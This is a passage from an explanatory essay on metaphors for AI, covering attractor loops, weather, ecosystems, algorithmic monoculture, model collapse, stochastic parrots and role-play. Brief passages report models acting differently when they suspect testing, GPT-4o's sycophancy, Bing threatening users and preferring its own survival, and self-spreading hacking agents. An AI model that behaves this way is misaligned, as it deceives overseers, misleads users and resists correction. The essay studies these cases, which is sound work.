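Suppose the model, at one point in a loop, gives a probability of 0.99 to the token that continues the loop and 0.01 to one that would end it. At a temperature of 1, the program leaves the loop about once in 100 passes. At a temperature of 0.5, by the rule given earlier, it leaves about once in 9,800. Each repetition also tends to make the next one more likely, because the repeated words are now in the context window. This effect levelled off in Farid's tests.

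At high temperatures the text became incoherent instead. Readable text appeared only in a narrow band of temperatures between the two, and for some prompts not at all. These tests mostly used small, old models such as GPT-2, but newer ones also get stuck. aphyr reports that ChatGPT 5.2 kept repeating the German phrase "geschniegelt und geschniegelt" and writing that it had got the phrase wrong.

Loops can also involve whole passages. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The versions soon settled into short cycles, even when the researchers changed the model, the prompt or the temperature.

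Conversations can also settle into stable patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that roughly captures its content and style, so that similar replies lie close together. Different models' debates began in the same region but ended in separate ones. The distance from each model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints. Repeated runs ended in similar places, as did runs in which the copies had no side to defend.

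Anthropic reported the best-known ending in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in at least 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into from many starting points. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached this kind of ending in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also classified the conversations.

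### Weather and climate

Nobody can forecast London's temperature on a particular day ten years from now, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January. Climate describes the averages and spread of weather over many years, which can be regular even when individual days are not.

The same is true of a language model. Suppose it answers 90 per cent of some type of question correctly and its errors are independent. There may be no way to tell whether it will get the next question right, but its score on 10,000 questions will fall between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent about 95 times in 100. The training penalty is also an average, over an enormous number of tokens. It falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and computing power, so they can use small models to estimate a large model's penalty before training the large one.

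But a smooth average can hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Farid describes training runs in which performance on new examples jumped long after the training penalty had levelled off. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly in larger models, though this is partly due to how researchers score the tests. An average also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Typos in the input change those conditions, and each new version of a model requires new measurements.

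Weather forecasters deal with uncertainty by estimating probabilities. Palmer explains that they typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and trust the result more when the forecasts stay close together. Relief agencies choose a probability in advance and send supplies as soon as the forecast risk of a disaster exceeds it. Someone using an AI agent could similarly give it the same task many times in slightly different words and count the failures.

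Suppose a human check costs £1 and prevents any error, and each error would cost £200. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. Fifty successful runs wouldn't show that the risk is that low, because an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of completing all 50. It would take about 600 runs without a failure to rule out an error rate of 0.5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. Someone also has to check the results of those runs, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

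### Flying through it

Some people in online debates about AI safety use the weather comparison to reassure others. Nobody can steer a storm or trace its every cause, they say, but people understand weather well enough to fly through it. They also compare AI to a rocket, whose exhaust engineers can't redirect once it is burning but can control through the rocket's design. On this view, developers can control a model through its training even if they can't explain each calculation it performs.

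Others reply that many people feel comfortable with AI because they assume it is ordinary software that its makers fully understand. Telling those people that AI is as unpredictable as the weather ought to make them more cautious.

Aviation shows how to make unpredictability tolerable. Airlines use aircraft that can withstand turbulence, send them around the worst storms and draw on decades of records. For an AI agent, the equivalents might be limits on which files it can change, human approval before any irreversible action, and a record of how often it fails. The first two don't require understanding the model. Reliable records are harder to build because developers replace models so often.

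Training gives developers only partial control over a model. They can usually make it better at a task by training it on more examples of that task, but training can also have effects they didn't intend, as when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic.

Meteorologists know the main equations of the atmosphere but can't calculate next month's weather from them. Developers similarly have trouble predicting a model's behavior from its parameters. But they have a great advantage because, as Farid points out, they can run a model millions of times and observe everything that happens inside it. Meteorologists can't rerun a day's real weather with one condition changed.

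### The storm that makes nothing wet

A language model can also be compared to the computer model that forecasts the weather, instead of to the weather itself. *I've Felt Like a Hallucinating LLM*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, compares it to a climate model. Both are mathematics and code that people have fitted to past data. A climate model predicts how the climate will develop from a given starting point, much as a language model predicts how a text will continue.

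This comparison leads to an old argument about minds. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he thought it equally mistaken to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, makes a more careful version of the argument about consciousness. It goes roughly as follows:

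1. A computer simulation of something does not produce the real thing unless the real thing is itself a computation. A simulated stomach digests nothing.
2. Consciousness is probably not just a computation.
3. A computer that simulated a brain, however accurately, would therefore probably not be conscious.

The storm example supports only the first premise, which few people dispute. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, David Reichert (2026) illustrates the exception with a pocket calculator. A detailed computer simulation of the calculator's hardware has no plastic case or wires, but it adds correctly, so it does everything that makes the original a calculator. A simulated brain could therefore be conscious if consciousness is like addition, but not if it is like wetness.

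Someone who uses the storm to show that computers can't be conscious has therefore assumed the answer. Reichert adds that it would be equally wrong to assume that an accurate brain simulation must be conscious. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett had already criticised Searle's paper in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*. Vallor's argument about the bathroom mirror also assumes its conclusion.

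Reichert believes that Seth himself uses the storm only as a reminder that simulations don't inherit every property of what they simulate. Seth's real case rests on the second premise, for which he gives several reasons:

- A computer program can run on many kinds of machine, but nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism.
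- The order of the steps is all that matters to an algorithm. It would be the same computation if a million years passed between one step and the next, whereas a living brain has to keep working continuously to stay alive.
- Much of what a brain does is to predict and regulate the state of its body, and Seth thinks that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive come from this.

Seth concludes that consciousness probably depends on life, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view and that he has no decisive argument for it. One of his reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all those creatures also have nervous systems and evolved on Earth, so we can't tell from these examples which shared feature matters. Reichert points out that Seth's view has its own difficulties, since anyone who holds it has to say what counts as living and which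 aspects of life consciousness requires.

An imitation can match a process without reproducing how it works, as AI weather forecasting shows. AI systems trained on past weather now forecast about as well as traditional models based on physics. According to Palmer, Tobias Selz and George Craig compared the two kinds of model by making the starting errors a thousand times smaller. These tiny errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as they should in theory, but not in the AI system, which made good forecasts without capturing the butterfly effect. Similarly, a chatbot could write like a conscious person but lack whatever makes people conscious, so its writing alone can't show whether it is conscious.

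The argument about simulated brains also has limited relevance to chatbots, because no developer builds a language model by simulating a brain. Even if a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious, it wouldn't follow that ChatGPT is. Seth points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is internally quite similar to a language model, and that nobody he knows of has called it conscious. He thinks people react differently to chatbots because chatbots use language.

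Many practical risks are the same whether a model thinks or only simulates thought. Unlike a simulated storm, which can't wet a street, a simulated blackmail letter is a real letter that someone can send.

### Waves and tsunamis

Even Seth's essay describes the rise of AI as "another breaking wave — potentially a tsunami". Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in 2024 that AI was hitting the labour market like a tsunami. These comparisons convey the size and speed of the change. They also suggest that people can only respond as they would to a tsunami, by giving warning, building defences and getting out of the way.

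The sentence "AI will sweep through the legal profession" doesn't mention anyone making a decision. "Law firms plan to replace junior staff with chatbots" could describe the same events, but readers are more likely to ask who made the plan and whether they could choose differently.

The wave metaphor fairly describes how AI looks to people who have no say in its development. A translator whose clients all switch to software has no more control over that than over the rain. Competition also limits what a single company can achieve by stopping, because its rivals may carry on. But AI development, unlike a storm, would stop if every government and company agreed to end it.

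Nobody owns or deploys the weather, but companies own or control most of the leading AI models and can retrain or withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a failed update to GPT-4o. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, it makes sense to ask who deployed it and who should pay.

Measuring the weather doesn't change it, but testing a model can change how it behaves. Developers often use test scores to guide further training, and a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during evaluations that it suspected it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not continue in ordinary use.

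Forecasting rain doesn't make it rain, but a forecast that every business will soon depend on AI may persuade managers to buy it before their competitors do. The forecast can then come true partly because they believed it, as happened with the imaginary bank run.

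## The ecosystem: AI as many interacting systems

An ecosystem consists of living things and the physical surroundings they interact with. Energy and materials flow through it as plants capture sunlight, animals eat the plants, and fungi and bacteria return nutrients to the soil. Nobody designs or runs it. According to Reboot's *What's in an Ecosystem?*, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel coined "ecology" in 1866. About seventy years later, Arthur Tansley coined "ecosystem", partly to stress that scientists choose where to draw the boundaries.

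Mirrors and oracles are comparisons for one AI system at a time, whereas "ecosystem" describes how many systems affect one another. People use it for at least three things:

| What people call an ecosystem | Its "organisms" | What flows between them | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's products and partners | Apps, devices, other firms | Money, data, customers | The company |
| A population of models and agents | AI systems, sometimes with their users | Messages, decisions, resources | Many owners, each for their own systems |
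| The information environment | Writers, publishers, models | Text and images | Nobody for the whole |

Business people mostly use "ecosystem" to mean a company's products. Researchers have learned more by comparing populations of agents, and the text models learn from, to ecosystems.

### Populations with a threshold

Ecologists have mathematical models of how populations grow, compete and crash. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from such models, so it borrows ecology's mathematics as well as its vocabulary.

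*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) does something similar for agents that do the hacking needed to establish more agents, while defenders remove some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders remove 10 per cent of the agents each day. If every agent works alone, the population grows whenever the average agent establishes more than 0.1 new agents a day, whatever the population's size. Now suppose that agents help one another, so that each one's daily rate is 0.001 times the size of the population. The population then grows only if it starts above 100 agents. Fifty agents, for example, would add 5 per cent a day and lose 10, so they would die out.

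A developer who tested one such agent, or fifty, would conclude that the population couldn't sustain itself. Thinking about populations is useful here, though the theory is deliberately simplified and isn't meant to make precise predictions. The invented rule also assumes that each extra agent helps as much as the last, which may understate the difficulty of coordinating a large group.

*Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) models a mixed population in which people and AI systems influence one another in pairs and in threes. For some settings of the model, an arbitrarily small change in the share of AI systems can switch the population between an undecided state and a polarised one. Applying the model to a real population would require measuring how strongly its members influence one another.

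Failures can also arise without any agent malfunctioning. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explores such failures through scenarios, including some set in electricity grids. In a simple case, every household has an agent that waits for cheap power. When the price drops, the agents all switch on the heaters at once and overload the grid. Each agent did what its owner wanted, and testing any one alone would have found nothing wrong.

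### Three lenders

Ecologists use "resilience" for a system's capacity to resist a disturbance or recover from it. *A synergistic future for AI and ecology* attributes resilience partly to redundancy, meaning that several members of an ecosystem can perform the same role. Redundancy helps only if a disturbance that kills one of these members spares another. Farmers give up that protection when they plant a single crop, a practice called monoculture, and researchers use the same word when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

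Suppose that three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay a loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If they share one model, it is 10 per cent. For 10,000 good applicants who each apply to all three:

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
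| Applicants rejected at least once | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| Applicants rejected everywhere | 10 | 1,000 |

The lenders make the same number of mistakes whether or not they share a model, but sharing one concentrates the mistakes on the same people, who then have no other lender to turn to. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing only the training data also reliably made outcomes more alike, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Research summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about particular people, so a person whom one model rejects might have been accepted by another.

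Monoculture can do harm in normal conditions, although crop failures suggest that it is dangerous only when something unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this is possible even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. Suppose that two firms take turns to hire from three candidates, one of whom is clearly the best. A shared algorithm ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The best candidate misses out only when ranked last, and so gets a job 80 per cent of the time.

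Now suppose each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the best candidate first only 55 per cent of the time, and second or last equally often otherwise. If the first recruiter passes over the best candidate, the second prefers that candidate to the remaining rival about 66 per cent of the time. The best candidate therefore gets a job in 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.66, or about 85 per cent, of cases. Each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, but the second judges the candidates independently of the first.

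Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. In it, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one of them gets nothing whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With random rankings, each candidate's chance of being that person is one third in both cases. Someone can even come second on every firm's list and remain unemployed because each firm preferred a different person.

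Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but then the number of jobs changes with the algorithms. The number of loans varies in the same way in the example of the three lenders. This is probably more realistic for loans than for jobs, since a lender with enough money can approve another good applicant, while a firm with one vacancy can't hire two people. Hedden and Raghavan also think a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to find and correct. They take the loss of independent opinions more seriously, and suggest that firms could in principle combine many algorithms into one, though they doubt this is practical.

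*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring by having language models score real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable.

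Kim and colleagues then gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked best when every firm used the same model, because a few favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. This agrees with the theory in Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). Sharing a model was worse for the firms, which missed more of the applicants whom human judges had rated highly. But the firms did better with the newest models than with a random, more varied selection of models, so accuracy can matter more than diversity.

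### Do models make the same mistakes?

Few markets rely on a single model, so it matters how independent different models are. Kim and colleagues examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

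Shared mistakes make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting the companies behind a set of models may overstate how diverse the set is.

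Copies of one model are less independent still. A standard formula converts N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters are worth ten independent ones if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0, but only one if it is 1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy. The gap is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the extra nine copies helped.

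*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These are harder to interpret, because part of the correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, and their errors would be identical on every toss. There are also signs that the models had seen the outcomes of some questions in training.

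Difficulty creates a similar problem for tests with right answers. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models answer all of those correctly, while each independently gets 40 per cent of the hard half right. Both score 70 per cent overall. Someone who knew only that score would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 58 per cent of the questions (0.7² + 0.3²). The actual figure is 76 per cent, even though the models have no connection other than taking the same test.

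Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes made certain questions look hard, and the correlation seemed to vanish. It returned as they added other companies' models. They could not determine which explanation was right for the smaller leaderboard.

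Three models may reject the same borrower because they share a flaw or because that kind of application is difficult for all of them. The reason makes no difference to the borrower, but it matters a great deal to a regulator, because requiring lenders to use different models would help only if the models have different weaknesses.

The evidence about open-ended writing is also in dispute. A study that called language models an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that the metaphors they wrote about time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, could not find the two clusters. They also object that the study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of writers look alike. Some excess similarity remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

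### Pollution

People publish a model's output on the web, where it can end up in another developer's training data. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* lists several pollution images for this, including the linguist Emily Bender's comparison of AI text to an oil spill. Maria Farrell's *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022) uses the image of fertiliser runoff for social media. The fertiliser washes off farmland into rivers, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen and kill everything else. Runoff seems the better comparison for AI text too, because it comes from many people doing something that benefits them, whereas an oil spill is an accident.

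Model collapse is the most precise version of the worry. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, and each later model on the output of the one before, the text deteriorated with each generation. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval buildings produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

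When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs in a 1,000-word text, and then generates 1,000 new words. A word that occurred once in the original has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of being missing from the new text. If it is missing, a model trained only on the new text would give it a probability of zero, and no later generation of models could recover it.

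Shumailov's main experiments replaced the old data with new output each time, but developers can keep what they have. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates the next batch around its estimate. Every batch adds a random error with variance v. If each generation uses only the latest batch, the errors add up to a variance of nv after n generations. If it pools all the batches, the nth makes up only 1/n of the data and moves the estimate by only 1/n of its error. The variance becomes

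v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64v. After 100 generations, the variance is 100v with replacement and about 1.6v with pooling. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in 2024, and found in experiments that language models trained on accumulated data did not collapse.

In later theoretical work, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because an error can stay within bounds without shrinking. Some of the argument about whether collapse is avoidable comes from using "collapse" to mean both error that grows without limit and error that stops shrinking.

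The pollution image also wrongly suggests that all machine-written text is harmful. Developers deliberately train models on solutions that other models wrote, after discarding those that fail an automatic check, and the check adds information that the first model lacked. Developers can avoid chatbot text by using older data, but an archive from 2021 contains nothing about 2026. For recent events, they have to use a mix of human and machine-written text and work out which parts to trust. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* counts this feedback from synthetic data among the features that make AI hard to govern.

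### Gardens with owners

Maria Farrell mainly objects to companies calling their own products an ecosystem. Google uses the word for everything attached to its Android operating system, and the Singapore stock exchange advertised "one trusted ecosystem" to companies that might list there. Farrell writes that when such companies say "ecosystem", they "mean snow-globe". The owner of an app store decides who may sell, on what terms, and how much of the money to keep, whereas organisms enter a real ecosystem without anyone's permission and nobody enforces the rules.

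She argues that the word benefits the owners because it suggests competition and choice where there is little of either, and because it lets them treat profit as part of the system and the damage as somebody else's problem. She recommends "built environment", or "plantation" for systems that harvest one crop, such as data for advertising. Her examples are platforms from before ChatGPT, but the argument also applies to a firm that builds its product on another company's model, since the model's owner can change the price or withdraw access. She intends "plantation" to suggest coerced labour, but that fits badly with someone who pays monthly for a chatbot and can cancel.

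Media scholars had a similar argument about news. Ivakhiv (2021), in *In defense of ecological metaphor*, quotes Anthony Nadler's objection that talk of a news ecosystem makes current trends look natural. The metaphor suggests that the market organises itself, which obscures the political and economic decisions behind it. Wave and tsunami metaphors also make AI as a whole look like a natural force and obscure the decisions behind it.

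Adrian Ivakhiv, who writes about media and ecology, replies that Nadler is criticizing a popular misunderstanding of ecology. Ecologists no longer assume that competition makes the whole flourish, or that an ecosystem ever reaches lasting stability. Organisms cooperate as well as compete, and they build much of their own surroundings. A good ecological description of media would therefore include laws, owners and business decisions as parts of the ecosystem.

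He is right about the science, but Nadler worries about what listeners infer, and most listeners aren't ecologists. An account of the AI ecosystem that lists contracts, investors and regulators alongside the models would satisfy both men, though a company's brochure is unlikely to include one.

Reboot argues that the comparison fails for a different reason, which is that somebody designed and wrote everything in the digital world. This is less true of language models than of app stores, because training, rather than a programmer, sets a model's parameters. But somebody still chose to train the model, sell it and connect it to other systems.

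Popular ideas of nature also include a balance that returns if people stop interfering. Maria Farrell recalls a 1980s computer simulation of rabbits and foxes, which uses a pair of equations:

rabbits: dR/dt = aR − bRF
foxes: dF/dt = cRF − dF

Here R and F are the numbers of rabbits and foxes, and a, b, c and d are fixed rates. When R falls below d/c, the foxes starve faster than they breed, and the rabbits recover. The foxes' success therefore limits itself, without anyone deciding to limit it. She argues that large technology companies face few such limits, since they can buy their rivals and lobby governments. Developers have a reason to keep bad text out of their training data, but that check works only if they act on it. There is also no earlier, healthy population of chatbots to return to.

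The related metaphor of a feral animal at least keeps the idea of an owner. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, compares AI to tame goats that escaped and stripped islands of their vegetation. A feral goat once belonged to somebody, so it makes sense to ask who let it out. That question is harder to answer for the three lenders. Each bought a respectable product, and the firm that sold it did not reject any applicants itself. A court or legislature would have to decide who owes the rejected applicant an explanation.

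## Parrot, actor, assistant, alien: metaphors about who is speaking

When a chatbot writes "I think", readers have to decide whether anybody is thinking. People who call it a parrot or autocomplete believe nobody is there. Others see a character, like a part in a play, or somebody with a job, like an assistant. Some see a mind so unlike a human one that ordinary psychology is a poor guide to it. These views lead people to expect different behaviour from the same system and to blame different parties when it goes wrong.

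### The parrot and the octopus

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and her colleagues wrote that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic, or random, parrot. The phrase became more famous than the paper, which, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out, also raised concerns about the size of the models, the origins of their data and the harm that human-sounding text can do.

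Bender had argued for the claim about meaning a year earlier, with Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Someone who hears "Could you open the window?" and understands it gets from e to i, which concerns an actual window. The argument goes roughly like this:

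1. Text contains expressions, but it does not contain the speakers' intentions or the windows.
2. A model that trains only on text can therefore learn only which expressions tend to occur together.
3. Those patterns don't show which intention goes with which expression, so the model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

Their illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals usually follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well enough. But then A reports that an angry bear is approaching and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to send.

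Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. A comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that the 2020 paper also said no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", which turned out to be wrong. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model is trained on a great deal of text about bears and sums. That's fair, but it means a system without meaning can pass the test if it has enough text. *Language writ large* takes roughly this position, arguing that models completely lack the link between words and things that people get from their senses and movements, and that some of the models' apparent understanding may come from regularities in language itself. That view is consistent, but it no longer predicts which questions a chatbot will fail.

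The argument also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller accepted that other kinds of data could supply some meaning, and many current models train on images as well. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, the reward depends on what each program does when it runs, information that its text does not contain.

A historian writing in Startwords raises a different objection, that meaning doesn't always require a speaker's intention. Historians find meaning in nursery rhymes and folktale motifs that never had a single author with a clear purpose.

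*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the slogan is false on some interpretations and still defensible on others. People who use it may mean any of these:

- A model repeats text it has seen. The new proofs described earlier refute this as a general claim.
- A model picks each word without regard to the words that will come later.
- A model tracks which words go together and represents nothing about the subject.
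- A model doesn't mean anything by what it writes.

Researchers can look inside a model to check whether it plans ahead and whether it represents what it is writing about, but checking whether it means anything by its words is much harder.

### Planning a rhyme

"Autocomplete" brings to mind a phone keyboard, which suggests a likely next word without planning the rest of the sentence. A co-author of the parrot paper, quoted in the same comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, defends "parroting" as a description of how models learn, which is by predicting the next piece of text. That is accurate for a base model, but training strengthens anything inside the model that improves its predictions, which can include a plan for the text ahead.

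In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they built a simplified copy of its calculation from parts called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model produced the first word of the second line.

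An active feature might have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers intervened to test this. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put a "green" feature in its place, the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

So a program that outputs one token at a time can still plan for a later token. The evidence covers one line of verse in one model, and the simplified copy only approximates that model. This evidence is enough to refute the claim that models never plan ahead, but it doesn't show how often or how far ahead they plan.

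### Concepts the model leaves unwritten

According to one theory in neuroscience, most brain activity is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

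A model's calculation runs through many layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues asked how a slight change to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the score of each possible token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Suppose that raising one internal number by 0.1 raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is 2 points per unit, so this number generally disposes the model to write "France". If another number raises the score by 0.3 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.3 in the next, its average effect is zero, and the method ignores it. In symbols:

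J = average of ∂h_final/∂h
word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of numbers in the middle layer and h_final is the list in the last layer. The function norm rescales the list, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it writes them. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the set of internal states it identifies the J-space.

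Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, describe several of the experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French":

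| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

A single change altered three different answers, which would be odd if the model only tracked which words tend to follow others. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic similarly reports that a model without its J-space still chats normally, uses correct grammar and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex reasoning. "Autocomplete" is a reasonable name for the abilities that remain.

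Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the brain. The brain's workspace depends on activity that circulates and sustains itself, which is largely absent from the model. They expect the brain to have cells specialised for the job, whereas the J-space uses the same numbers as everything else in the model. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events. They wanted better evidence that a concept enters the J-space all at once, as it does in human awareness, and later analyses partly provided it.

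The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its first count of about 25 active concepts included several words for the same idea. Anthropic invited the commentaries on its own model, though one, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example, also says that the work doesn't settle the question.

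Bender and Koller could accept all of this. The J-space connects the word "French" with the word "franc", but they would say it doesn't connect "franc" with an actual coin.

### An improviser

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot is playing a part, which would explain why it often says "I" even if it has no settled self. The developer's instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. The metaphor lets people talk about what the character wants or believes without attributing wants or beliefs to the model.

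They soon qualify the comparison, because an actor in a scripted play studies one part in advance, whereas a model is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on one. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in hidden text, as a model that reasons before it answers might now do.

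*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who uses the name janus, argues that a base model fits none of the usual types, such as oracle or tool, and is better described as a simulator. The characters it produces, called simulacra, relate to the simulator as physical things relate to the laws of physics. A simulated liar has a reason to lie that the simulator doesn't share.

The theory helps explain why, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, declared its love for one and told another that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and murderous computers are stock characters in fiction, so when a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the model will tend to continue it. They deny that users who provoke this behaviour have exposed the model's true self, because they think it has none.

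They were writing mainly about base models, and said it was unclear whether the comparison would survive post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three Anthropic researchers, think it largely does (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When people use Claude, they are mostly dealing with that character.

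### Six thousand pieces of unsafe code

The actor comparison implies that if developers reward a model for a particular answer, the model should become more like the kind of character who would give it, even on unrelated subjects.

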